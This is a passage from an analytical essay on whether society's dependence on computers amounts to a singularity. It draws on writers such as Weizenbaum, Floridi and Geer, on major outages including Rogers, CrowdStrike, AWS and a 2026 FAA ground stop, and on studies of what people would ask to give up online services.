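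Interest rates might give some warning of faster growth, which is one reason the Stanford Digital Economy Lab includes them. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. Rates can therefore rise before growth does, but only if savers expect that growth. Rates can also rise for other reasons, such as heavy government borrowing.

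The objection weakens the tests as forecasts but not as evidence about the past. If computing had crossed such a threshold in 1969 or 1995, growth would have soared in the following decades and information capital would now dominate production. Neither has happened, so the spread of computing was not a singularity in the sense of a break in economic growth.

The record looks more like the middle case of the model, with an elasticity of about one and a small share of income for computing. If information capital earns 5% of income and improves by 20% a year, the formula for that case gives an extra percentage point of annual growth. Oliner and Sichel estimated that the use of information capital added about that much to growth in the late 1990s.

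It is harder to rule out that these decades were the slow start of a later acceleration, because growth in Nordhaus's simulation is not clearly extraordinary until capital's share of income nears 80%. But on that path, computing's share of capital should have been rising throughout. In the United States, information-processing equipment has only recently regained its early-2000s share of business equipment.

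## What it means to be unable to do without computers

The other main reason for calling computing a past singularity is that society reorganised itself around computers and can no longer go back. Growth figures show how much computing has added to the economy, but not how much people would lose without it, and the two can differ widely. For example, households in rich countries spend only about 1% of their income on tap water, yet a city without it becomes almost uninhabitable within days.

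### Measuring dependence

A society's dependence on a technology is the loss it would suffer without the technology, after using whatever substitutes it has. Three questions help to estimate that loss:

- What would people lose if the technology stopped working?
- How much could they recover with a fallback, meaning a working way to do the same job when the computer system that normally does it fails?
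- How long would they need to build an alternative?

Suppose two pharmacies each fill 400 prescriptions a day by computer, and both systems break down permanently. One pharmacy has kept its paper forms, so it fills 300 prescriptions a day for the ten days it takes to get a full replacement. It loses 1,000 prescriptions. The other threw its forms away and fills none for 30 days, so it loses 12,000. The two pharmacies used computers equally, but by this measure the second depended on them twelve times as much. The measure is crude because it counts every prescription the same, and a day without insulin does more harm than a day without hay fever tablets.

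Frequent use is a poor guide to dependence. Someone who checks football scores fifty times a day would lose little without a phone, while someone who needs a pacemaker may go weeks without thinking about the chip inside it. Dependence also differs from habit, because people who give up a habit usually miss it less as time passes, whereas a town that loses its water pumps is worse off with each day.

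People can also be controlled by a technology without depending on it. A courier may follow a routing program's instructions and still be able to deliver the parcels with a map. The computer security specialist Dan Geer wrote in *A Rubicon* (2018) that an algorithm is autonomous if people cannot question its decisions, if they cannot correct it, or if they cannot locate it. He thought dependence could make a loss of control permanent, because once people rely on an algorithm that nobody can question, going back to a simpler one is expensive and perhaps impossible.

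Dependence can be indirect, too. In ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, Geer described how his small local bank agreed, at his request, to switch off online access to his account and raise an alarm if anyone tried to use it. But this removed only his direct dependence on the internet, since the bank itself presumably runs on computers.

### Weizenbaum on how computers became indispensable

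Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became famous in the 1960s for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Many users believed the program felt empathy, which disturbed him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that society had not needed computers at first but had become unable to do without them.

*Eliza's world*, Nicholas Carr's appreciation of Weizenbaum on Rough Type, quotes the central passage. Weizenbaum wrote that a computer becomes indispensable once it is so enmeshed in a structure that nobody can remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure". He admitted that this was almost a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that bringing computers into an activity may be irreversible. He argued that modern society could have survived the post-war years without computers, but government and business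 adopted them uncritically, and they soon became essential to society "in the form that the computer itself had been instrumental in shaping".

Academic Loitering's *computer power conserves power* (2021) recounts Weizenbaum's example of air defence. The engineer Jay Forrester told the United States Navy that people in a military organisation could not pass information to one another fast enough for modern air warfare. Weizenbaum replied that the armed forces could have stopped making such decisions centrally, or reorganised so that smaller units made them locally. The computer let them keep their central command. He saw the same pattern in business, where managers who studied their operations before buying a computer often found large improvements that did not require one, but many bought one anyway for fashion or prestige.

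Weizenbaum didn't show that the alternatives would have worked. A jet bomber flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres a minute, and local units that each saw only part of its route might have responded too late. But his account of how dependence arose doesn't require the alternatives to have been equally good, because a society can choose a technology freely and later be unable to give it up.

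His argument counts against calling computing a singularity, because he thought computers had arrived "just in time" to save political and social institutions that might otherwise have had to change radically or collapse.

Kevin Kelly tested the central passage in The Technium's *The Machine That Made Us* by replacing "computer" with "printing". The passage still made sense, and he thought "writing" or "the alphabet" would have worked too. He concluded that being indispensable is no reason for alarm, because literacy had improved people's lives. The substitution also shows that computing is not the first technology to become indispensable, though it can't show whether people depend on each one to the same degree.

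### Floridi's hyperhistory

In *Hyperhistory, the Emergence of the MASs, and the Design of Infraethics*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi divides human societies by how they relate to information and communication technologies. In prehistory, people have none. In history, which began with writing about 6,000 years ago, people use them to record and transmit information but depend more on other technologies, especially those that supply energy. In "hyperhistory", machines also process information, and both personal and social welfare require them.

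These are ways of living, so all three exist at once. Floridi places some isolated Amazonian peoples in prehistory, most of humanity in history and only some societies in hyperhistory. As a test, he suggests that only a hyperhistorical society can be "vitally threatened" by a cyber attack. He writes that you can't unplug such a society from its information technology "without turning it off".

The test shows what a society stands to lose, but reveals little about its fallbacks. Suppose two countries are equally computerised, and hackers shut down the control systems of both their electricity grids. If engineers in one country can restore power by hand within a few hours and those in the other need three months, only the second country faces a threat to its survival.

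Floridi considers the move to hyperhistory one of the most significant steps humanity has ever taken, but he rejects the singularity. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), he called the idea that superintelligence is likely to arrive in the foreseeable future "ludicrously implausible". He accepted that machines were outperforming people at more and more tasks, but thought them no cleverer than a toaster. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022), he compared the intelligence of current and foreseeable technologies to that of an abacus, which is zero.

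That comparison no longer describes well what machines can do, since AI agents have now proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Floridi could reply that he meant understanding, not performance. His account of dependence holds either way, because people can depend completely on machines that understand nothing, such as water pumps. He can therefore consistently believe both that society depends on computers and that no singularity has happened.

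### Geer on disappearing fallbacks

In *A Rubicon*, Geer worries that people are discarding the alternatives to digital systems. He starts from the idea that risk comes from dependence, a principle he repeated in The Cipher Brief's *An exclusive chat with cyber legend Dan Geer* after a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike. Older, manual methods seldom fail together. A jammed cash register does not stop the one next door or affect the post. Software systems often share components, so one flaw can disable many of them at once, and the connections are hard to see because the systems are so complex.

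Spare copies help only against some failures. A second server protects a hospital if the first one overheats, but an attacker who finds a flaw in one can use it against both. Geer concludes that a fallback against deliberate attack must work by a different mechanism, such as paper records or hand-operated switches.

People must also know how to use it. Geer's example is aviation, where autopilots do most of the flying and pilots get less practice. He cites the journalist William Langewiesche, who studied the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 and described a spiral in which poor human performance leads to more automation, which makes human performance worse. Safety can have a similar effect. As failures become rarer, people trust a system more and rely on it more, so the next failure does greater damage.

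Society has already paid for its analogue systems, and Geer thinks it could keep them working at modest cost. If they decay, he expects recreating them to cost more than any government could raise. Only countries that built telephone lines, paper archives and mechanical controls before going digital still have such systems to preserve.

Geer gives no figures for these costs, and the decline sometimes reverses. Cash is one of his examples. When he wrote, Massachusetts was the only American state that required shops to accept it, but New Jersey and Rhode Island passed similar laws in 2019. To keep a fallback in use, staff also need regular practice at a slower way of working.

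His argument does show a problem with relying on charts of internet use to date when people came to depend on computers. If a hospital has kept all its records on computers for twenty years, and then shreds its last paper forms and stops training staff to use them, it becomes much more dependent on computers even though its use of computers hasn't changed.

Geer compares dependence on computers with Ireland's dependence on the potato. The potato helped the population double in sixty years, and by the 1840s a large part of the country ate little else. Nobody could see the full danger until blight destroyed the crop.

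### Digital information and DNA

In *Information in the Biosphere* (2016), the biologists Michael Gillings and Darrell Kemp and the communication researcher Martin Hilbert argue that a major evolutionary transition is already under way, in which biology, technology and society are merging. Earlier transitions on their list include the replacement of RNA by DNA as the store of genetic information and the origins of many-celled organisms and language. They say that society's dependence on digital technology is beyond dispute and "often life-sustaining".

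They compare digital storage with DNA by counting four DNA letters as one byte:

| Store of information | Approximate size in bytes |
|---|---|
| One human genome | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| One genome for each of 7.2 billion people | 10¹⁹ |
| All digital storage in 2014 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| All DNA in all cells on Earth | 1.3 × 10³⁷ |

Digital storage was about 500 times larger than a collection of everyone's genomes, but the DNA in all living cells held about 2.6 million billion times more information than digital storage. Gillings and colleagues estimate that digital information could catch up in about 110 years if it keeps growing by 30–38% a year. That estimate requires growth of 38%, and at 30% it would take about 135 years.

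Even 30% may be too high, because digital storage grew partly by replacing paper, film and tape, and that switch is nearly complete. At 23% a year, the combined growth rate of digital and analogue storage, catching up would take about 170 years. Matching the world's DNA would also take about five billion tonnes of silicon, or roughly 500 years of current production, even if a device could store each bit in a single silicon atom.

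The totals include repeated copies of the same information, so they don't measure how much of it is distinct. Any two people share about 99.9% of their DNA sequence, and nearly every cell in a body carries a copy of the same genome. Digital storage also contains many duplicates.

Measuring the flow of information instead of the stock gives a similar picture. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) estimates that bacteria and similar microbes exchange about 10²⁴ bits a second through chemical signals, roughly a billion times the internet's traffic in 2022. If that traffic kept growing by 26% a year, technology would overtake the microbes in about 90 years. The estimate for microbes is rough, because nobody knows how many are communicating at any moment. By either measure, living things are still far ahead of technology, and if technology overtook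 them a century from now, that would not show that a singularity has already happened.

### Can people still reproduce without computers?

The idea of a major evolutionary transition comes from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In their 1995 book, they described two features of such transitions: the way life stores and transmits information changes, and units that used to reproduce independently "can replicate only as part of a larger whole" afterward. For example, mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can now multiply only inside cells.

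Gillings and colleagues rely mainly on the change in information. Digital copying is cheap and almost free of errors, so computing has a good claim by that standard, though so do writing and printing. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in an essay also called *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, like the 1995 book, would drop the information standard. He considers it vague and thinks biologists are more likely to reach a general theory if they study only cases in which independent units form a larger one. Dropping it would remove language and the switch from RNA to DNA from the list. Szathmáry has defended keeping both standards because they tend to be met together. Many-celled bodies, for instance, needed a new way for dividing cells to pass on their specialised roles.

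Computing clearly fails the test of reproduction. About 2 billion people are offline, and they have children, as people did before the 1940s. Computers help doctors save many mothers and babies, but that affects how many survive, not whether people can reproduce. Natural selection has also had little time to work, since eighty years is only about three generations.

Evolutionary biologists often set a stricter standard. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, require the members of a group to depend on one another for reproduction and to have almost no conflicts of interest. They judge that human societies meet neither condition, even without considering technology. Computing adds new conflicts, such as those between a social network's users and the company that sells their attention to advertisers.

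Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, disagrees, arguing that human society is going through such a transition because individuals and small groups can hardly ever leave it and survive entirely on their own. But he dates this near-complete "inseparability" to the first Mesopotamian city-states, about 5,800 years ago, when people began to specialise in different trades. He concedes that there are no data on how often people broke away before then. If he is right, people became unable to live apart from one another long before anyone built a computer, and computing has only connected them more closely.

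The closest biological model for people and computers is a partnership between different species. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey 2023) describes how one might form if a law required everyone to carry an AI device and copy its contents to a device for each child. People and devices would then reproduce together, and selection would favour pairs that worked well, until neither could manage alone. Rainey points out that the devices would depend fully on people from the start, while people would not yet depend fully on the devices. He thinks such a transition has not happened yet but could begin soon. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi 2026) continues the discussion by examining what would make a person and an AI system a single thinking individual as well as an evolutionary one.

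### Computers still need people

A common objection to such claims is that computers depend on people to build, repair and power them. Gillings and colleagues reply that animals and plants can't reproduce without energy either. The comparison is weak, because a hungry animal can look for food and its body contains everything it needs to reproduce, whereas a data centre can't look for fuel or make its own chips.

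Maize is a better example for their side. Its kernels stay attached to the cob inside a tight husk, so the plant can hardly spread its seeds and would soon die out without farmers. It is nonetheless alive, and whole civilisations have depended on it. Computers can therefore need people and still be one half of a partnership. But people don't need computers in the same way, because they can reproduce without them.

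The fact that people have to build and maintain computers doesn't make society less dependent on them. Dutch engineers built the dykes and pumps that keep the low-lying parts of the Netherlands dry. These need constant maintenance, but the people who live there would still be flooded without them. The need for human help is a much stronger objection to an intelligence explosion, which has to run largely without it.

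### If every computer stopped

Suppose that every programmable chip in the world stops working, including those in cars, pumps and phones, but nothing else breaks.

If all computers stopped working for an hour, many of the roughly one million people in the air at that moment would die, because computers control the engines of most modern airliners. Some hospital patients would die too. Most other people would lose an hour's work or be stuck in a stalled car. But the effects would last longer than the hour, because power stations would shut down and engineers can need a day or more to restart a large grid.

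If computers stopped working for a month, cities would be in the greatest danger. Shops hold only a few days' food, and without power most cities would soon lose their water supply. A family that grows its own food and draws water from a well would be much safer than one in a city apartment. Engineers could probably run some power stations by hand, starting with hydroelectric dams. Governments could ration food on paper, as Britain did for nearly 50 million people in the Second World War, but British officials had spent years preparing. Most of the deaths would result from delays in organising alternatives that people already know how to build.

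People could clearly live without computers permanently. In 1950 the world had about 2.5 billion people and only a handful of experimental computers. In 1980 it had about 4.4 billion people, and very few of the farms that fed them had a computer. Returning to such a world would be difficult. The United States employed roughly 350,000 telephone operators in 1950, and it no longer has the switchboards or the trained staff. Computers now run many of the machine tools that could make new switchboards. People would also lose nearly all stored information, including most bank records and engineering drawings. Rebuilding might take ten or twenty years, though any figure is a guess. After that, people would be poorer and communicate more slowly, but much of industrial society could function again.

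The danger is therefore greatest in the first weeks and months, when stocks are running out and the alternatives are not ready. A society that had kept its fallbacks working, as Geer recommends, would suffer far fewer deaths in that period.

If the internet stopped but computers kept working, the losses would be much smaller at first. Aircraft could land and hospitals could read their local records. But payments, deliveries and many programs people use at work would fail, because they rely on distant machines.

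### Electricity, writing and fertiliser

Computing is not the only technology that people would struggle to live without, and losses arrive at very different speeds:

| Technology lost | After an hour | After a month | For good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Crashes and blackouts | Hunger and thirst in cities | A poorer industrial society, after a dangerous transition |
| Electricity | Blackouts and no computing | The same, with no grid to restart | Steam, gas and muscle power |
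| Writing | Confusion | Law, medicine and trade by word of mouth | Much less knowledge passed on |
| Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser | No effect | Little effect outside the planting season | Far too little food |

Losing electricity would be worse than losing computers, because modern computers need electricity and people would also lose electric light, motors and refrigeration. People could still have electricity without computers, since engineers ran power grids for more than half a century before they had computers and could learn to do so again. This weakens Floridi's suggestion that information technology overtakes energy technology in importance in the most advanced societies.

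Writing is harder to judge, because it is a skill as well as a set of objects. If people could no longer read or write, programmers could not work in their present languages, and nobody could check a contract or look up a dose in a medical handbook. Speech, memory and sound recordings would replace only some of what was lost. Writing is probably essential to industrial society, but not to every large state. The Inca governed perhaps ten million people without writing as it is usually understood, and kept their accounts on knotted cords.

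Losing synthetic fertiliser would have the slowest effect and perhaps the largest. In 1913 the German company BASF opened the first factory to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which gave farmers an almost unlimited supply of nitrogen fertiliser. *How a Century of Ammonia Synthesis Changed the World* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that this fertiliser was feeding about 48% of humanity. Without it, farmers could use more manure and grow more beans and clover, which add nitrogen to the soil, and people could eat less meat. These changes would save many lives, but they probably wouldn't feed eight billion people. As with the potato in Ireland, the population has grown to a size it may be unable to sustain without the technology.

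### Necessary or sufficient for a singularity

Dependence on a technology is not enough to make its spread a singularity. More lives probably depend on synthetic fertiliser than on computers, yet hardly anyone thinks a singularity began when industrial ammonia production started in 1913. Someone could still hold that dependence is enough, and count fertiliser, electricity and writing as singularities too. Computing would then be one of several, and not obviously the most important.

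A singularity does not require dependence either. In Good's intelligence explosion, a machine could surpass its designers and transform the world before anyone relied on it. A change can also overturn people's lives without being useful to them. After 1492, European ships brought conquest and epidemics to the peoples of the Americas, who did not depend on those ships.

A lasting break in economic growth would almost certainly create dependence, because people would get used to the new output and populations might grow to match it. But this dependence would result from the break and could take generations to develop.

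Dependence matters most for definitions that require a permanent change, such as Kurzweil's. If billions of people would suffer or die without computers, they have a strong reason never to give them up. But a change can be hard to reverse for other reasons. Countries keep nuclear weapons because they fear rivals who have them, even though almost nobody relies on these weapons in daily life.

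## What failures, shutdowns and experiments show about dependence

Large computer systems fail often enough to show part of what would happen if every computer stopped, which nobody can test directly. After the worst failures, companies and regulators usually publish an account of what broke, which fallbacks worked and how long repairs took.

### Repair crews who needed the broken system

On 8 July 2022, the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers lost its whole network for about 26 hours. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the country's regulator, traces the failure to a clean-up of configuration files. During it, staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information some routers passed to the central ones. The central routers had no protection against overload and crashed within minutes.

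The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk algorithm lowered the rating to low because the earlier phases had gone well, so nobody had to test the change in a laboratory. This resembles Geer's warning that people rely more on a system as its failures become rarer.

More than 12 million Rogers customers lost mobile, home phone and internet service. They included Interac, which handles Canadian debit payments, so many shops could take only cash or credit cards. Many people could not reach the emergency number, 9-1-1. According to Xona Partners, phones did not automatically switch to a rival network because Rogers' radio masts were still working, although the network behind them could not carry the calls. Some calls got through on the older 2G and 3G systems, and some newer phones found another network automatically.

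Rogers' own staff depended on the network they were trying to repair. Engineers lost remote access to the routers and had to travel to them, and Rogers had to send its staff SIM cards from other companies so they could phone one another. The staff took about 14 hours to find the cause.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had a comparable failure at its Northern Virginia data centres on 19 and 20 October 2025. As a safeguard, AWS runs three copies of the program that updates the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database many of its other services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how this safeguard helped to cause the failure. One copy fell behind and replaced the newest addresses with old ones. Another copy then deleted the old addresses as out of date, leaving an empty record that the automatic system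 could not repair.

Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. The software that manages AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them and became overloaded when it tried to reconnect. AWS had no established procedure for that situation. Running servers kept working, and customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use them. But customers could not start new servers for much of the day, and callers to some companies' call centres heard busy tones or silence. The messaging app Signal was also down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

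### Ten days and nine months

Companies can usually fix faulty software with another update, but this did not work for many of the computers that crashed after the CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024. The update required CrowdStrike's security program to check 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one from memory it was not supposed to use, Windows crashed. SecurityWeek lists the lack of a specific test among the causes.

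About 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. Technicians often had to delete the faulty file from each computer in person. Some airports wrote boarding passes by hand, and some hospitals postponed operations.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the usual number of Windows machines were connected again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Restoring the machines was not always enough to restore service. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up, while most of its rivals recovered sooner. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected, which supports Geer's view that a fallback should work by a different mechanism.

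Change Healthcare, an American company owned by UnitedHealth, took much longer to recover. It passes bills and payments between insurers and hospitals, doctors and pharmacies, and handled about 15 billion transactions a year. On 12 February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to enter a remote-access system that required no second proof of identity. Nine days later, they encrypted the company's files. UnitedHealth disconnected Change Healthcare's computer system and paid a ransom of $22 million, but still had to rebuild much of the system.

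Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, so some patients paid the full price or went without their medicine. Hospitals could still treat people but had trouble getting paid. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 74% reported direct effects on patient care and 94% reported financial effects. Hospitals submitted claims on paper or switched to Change's competitors, which most found difficult.

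Electronic pharmacy claims were largely working again after about two weeks, but Change did not fully restore its main billing service until November, nine months after the attack. In the meantime, UnitedHealth lent healthcare providers about $9 billion. Money was the most important fallback because it gave hospitals time to find other ways to send their bills.

### Grounded aircraft and missing email

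On 13 November 2026, a failure stopped nearly all departures in the United States for almost five hours. The contractor L3Harris was replacing an old copper connection with optical fibre at a remote Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) site in Arkansas. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that the fibre line had a fault the technician did not know about, and that when the technician forced the change through, a flood of signals spread over the backup copper line (Texas Public Radio, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). L3Harris blamed incompatible routers (Los Angeles Times, *FAA leader faces Congress*, 2026).

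Older equipment on the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable. Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude air traffic, at times on both the primary and backup lines. The backup lines gave little protection because the same connection attempts could reach them too.

Keeping aircraft on the ground was the more effective fallback. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that some radio frequencies and radar feeds remained available and that critical medical, police and military flights continued. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Their onboard computers still worked, so the danger was far smaller than if every chip had stopped.

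Departures resumed at 8.15 that evening, but aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, and *US air travel largely back to normal as funding fight brews* (2026) describes travel as mostly normal by the Monday.

An unrelated failure at Microsoft had begun a day earlier and cut off many users' email for almost 24 hours. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, a defect dormant since a July update took effect when extra traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, reached servers that were already short of capacity. As servers failed, the system passed their work to the remaining ones, which then failed too. More than 80% were unresponsive within two hours, and when engineers restarted them, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again.

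Most organisations fell back on telephones and paper. Toronto hospitals said patient care was unaffected because people could still phone the clinics. Arab News' *England’s health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage* reports that the health service used other computer systems or paper records, but these did not replace everything. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) describes cancelled operations and disruption to urgent cancer referrals.

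Some fallbacks turned out to depend on email. Worcestershire County Council's phones and online forms worked, but IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026) reports that people could not log in to two of its social care portals because the login codes came by email. Phones were also of limited use to staff who kept their colleagues' numbers in the failed system. However, Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft's servers held the delayed emails and delivered them later.

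### How reliable the cost estimates are

The official accounts of the Rogers and AWS failures do not estimate the cost to society. Most available figures come from private firms, some of which sell insurance against such failures or advice about them. These firms include NetBlocks, which monitors internet access; Parametrix, a cloud monitoring and insurance company; CyberCube, which models losses for insurers; and Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm.

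| Failure | Estimated cost | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers | C$142 million | NetBlocks | Lost national output |
| Change Healthcare | $3.1 billion | UnitedHealth | The company's own losses in 2024 |
| CrowdStrike | $5.4 billion | Parametrix | Losses of Fortune 500 companies, except Microsoft |
| AWS | $38–581 million | CyberCube | Insured losses |
| Ground stop | $1.9 billion | Anderson Economic Group | Passengers' lost time and expenses |
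| Microsoft email | $7 billion | Anderson Economic Group | Losses of employers and users worldwide |

These figures cannot be used to rank the failures because they measure different losses. For the Microsoft failure alone, Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) gives an estimate of $300–500 million in insured losses, about a twentieth of the $7 billion in the table. TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions* quotes Parametrix's chief executive, who put worldwide losses from the CrowdStrike update at about $15 billion, nearly three times the figure for the largest American companies. The Change Healthcare figure excludes losses to hospitals and patients.

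The estimate for the ground stop is easier to check. According to *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion* (Mathews, 2026), the analysts counted the flight delays and cancellations above the usual number over four days, then added up the value of passengers' time and their hotel, meal and transport costs. Most of the total depends on how much an hour of a traveller's time is worth. The estimate excludes the airlines' losses, which the brokerage Bernstein put at about $345 million for the four largest.

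Estimates of what an outage costs are less reliable for office work because people can catch up. If an accountant files papers during a day without email and answers the messages the next day, the firm may lose very little, even though it paid a full day's wages. Estimates can also count the same loss twice, once when a supplier misses a sale and again when the customer goes without the goods. Cuthbertson wrote in *Microsoft outage is ‘one of the most economically damaging in history’* that there was no way to measure the total cost accurately.

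Anderson Economic Group's figures allow a rough comparison with electricity. According to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026), the firm estimates that the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada cost nearly $10.7 billion in today's money, or about $214 for each of the roughly 50 million people affected. The Microsoft failure affected roughly 420 million people and cost about $17 each. Some people lost power for more than a day, but the gap is large enough to suggest that losing electricity is much worse than losing email.

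### The year 2000 problem

In the late 1990s, many people feared that computers around the world would fail at once. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a program might read "00" as 1900. Some experts expected little more than errors in bills and interest payments, but others feared that power grids, banks and air traffic control would stop working on 1 January 2000.

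Governments and companies spent years searching for faulty dates. The consulting firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300–600 billion, and the US Department of Commerce put the American share at about $100 billion. These totals are uncertain, partly because many organisations took the opportunity to replace equipment they would soon have replaced anyway.

The change of date to 2000 caused few serious failures. An American ground station had trouble processing images from spy satellites for several days. Some British card terminals had already failed on 28 December, because they checked dates four days ahead, and shops went back to paper slips. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until May.

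Countries that had prepared little, such as Italy and Russia, also had few failures. The economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), took this as evidence that much of the Y2K spending had been unnecessary. He pointed out that many small American businesses and schools had also done little and had no serious trouble. He thought most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

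Late starters might have escaped for other reasons too. Companies such as Microsoft and IBM corrected products they sold everywhere, so a bank in Rome could benefit from repairs made for a bank in New York. Late starters could also copy methods and software tools others had already paid for. Russia had fewer automated systems, and its staff were used to running equipment by hand when machines failed. Many control systems, such as those in power stations, used dates only to label their records.

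The comparison therefore doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had prepared, though it does suggest that the most alarming forecasts exaggerated the danger from the faults that remained. The episode tested how fragile the systems were, but since nearly all computers kept working, it shows little about how well society would have managed without them.

### When governments switch off the internet

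Internet shutdowns ordered by governments can last much longer than technical failures. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 in 54 countries in 2024, more than in any earlier year it had recorded. Governments order them during protests, wars, elections and school examinations. The count includes blocks on particular services as well as complete shutdowns. A two-hour cut in one district counts the same as a national blackout lasting weeks, so the count doesn't measure lost time.

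On 29 September 2025, the Taliban government cut off nearly all internet access in Afghanistan, a country of more than 40 million people. Mobile phone calls failed too because they used the same fibre-optic network. Airlines cancelled flights to and from Kabul, banks could not make many payments, and families lost contact with relatives abroad. United Nations staff, who were helping earthquake survivors, had to rely on radio and a few satellite connections. Service returned after about two days.

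Afghanistan is far less computerised than Canada, and most Afghans did not use the internet before the shutdown. Yet the shutdown quickly stopped services that people without internet access relied on, such as banks and telephones. Floridi's test is whether a cyber attack would pose a mortal threat, so it could easily miss this indirect dependence.

Indian-administered Kashmir had one of the longest shutdowns. The Indian government cut phones and the internet there in August 2019, when it ended the region's special constitutional status. It restored phone service in stages, but allowed almost no public internet access until January 2020 and no high-speed mobile internet until February 2021. Some residents took a train to the town of Banihal, just outside the Kashmir Valley, to send applications and business emails from internet cafés.

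The Kashmir Chamber of Commerce estimated that businesses in the valley lost about 179 billion rupees, or $2.5 billion, in the first four months of the crisis. But soldiers were also enforcing curfews, many shops stayed shut and tourists had left. The estimate includes losses from all of these causes, and nobody can say precisely how much was due to the loss of the internet.

Other estimates of shutdown costs rely on simple formulas. A common one multiplies a country's daily output by the share that depends on the internet and by the number of days without access. If output is $500 million a day and the share is 5%, the estimate for a four-day shutdown is $100 million. This assumes that all internet business stops, that none of it moves to the phone or is postponed until after the shutdown, and that other businesses are unaffected. The first two assumptions make the estimate too high and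 the third makes it too low. The formula also assigns the same cost to every day, although by the tenth day people may have found alternatives or run out of money.

### What people ask to give up search, email and Facebook

Outages show what happens when everyone in an area loses a service. Economists have also asked individuals how much money they would want for giving one up. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered each person a single, randomly chosen sum to go without a service for a year. The median asking price is the sum that half of them would accept.

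In 2017, the median American internet user asked for $17,530 to give up search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for digital maps and $322 for social media. The first three add up to about $29,600, nearly as much as the median American adult's income that year.

These choices were hypothetical, but the economists also tested Facebook with real money. They selected some participants at random and paid them only if they stayed off Facebook for a month. The median asking price was about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. At the 2017 price, a year would cost about $450, so the hypothetical answers were not obviously inflated, at least for social media.

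For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections to study what happened to people who left the site. The median user wanted about $100 to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose some of the users who would do it for less than $102 to deactivate their accounts.

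Leaving Facebook for four weeks freed about an hour a day. People spent some of it watching television alone and some with friends and family, and they also used other social media less. They knew less about current news and held less polarised political opinions. Their reported well-being rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the four weeks, they used Facebook about 23% less than the comparison group.

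People therefore asked for a substantial sum to give up something that, on average, made them slightly less happy. They may still have been right to value it, since they may have cared about news or keeping in touch as well as happiness. But some of the asking price reflected habit, which weakened after a few weeks away. Search and email might be different, because many people need them for work. Nobody has run a comparable experiment in which thousands of people lost either one.

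### One person's price and a whole society's loss

The payment one person would demand to give up a service can be much higher than the loss to each person if everyone gave it up together. If only one person gives up email, their employer, bank and child's school will still send messages by email. If everyone lost it, these organisations would have to use phones, letters or some other system.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this difference in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, American college students asked for $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave. Leaving changed from a loss to a gain because part of the app's value lay in not being the only person without it.

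For other services, the asking price may be far too low. A person who gives up digital maps can still buy food delivered by a driver who uses them, and someone who gives up search can ask a friend to look something up. These substitutes would disappear if everyone lost the service. Each price also applies only while the other services remain, so adding up the prices of search, email and maps does not measure the loss of all three.

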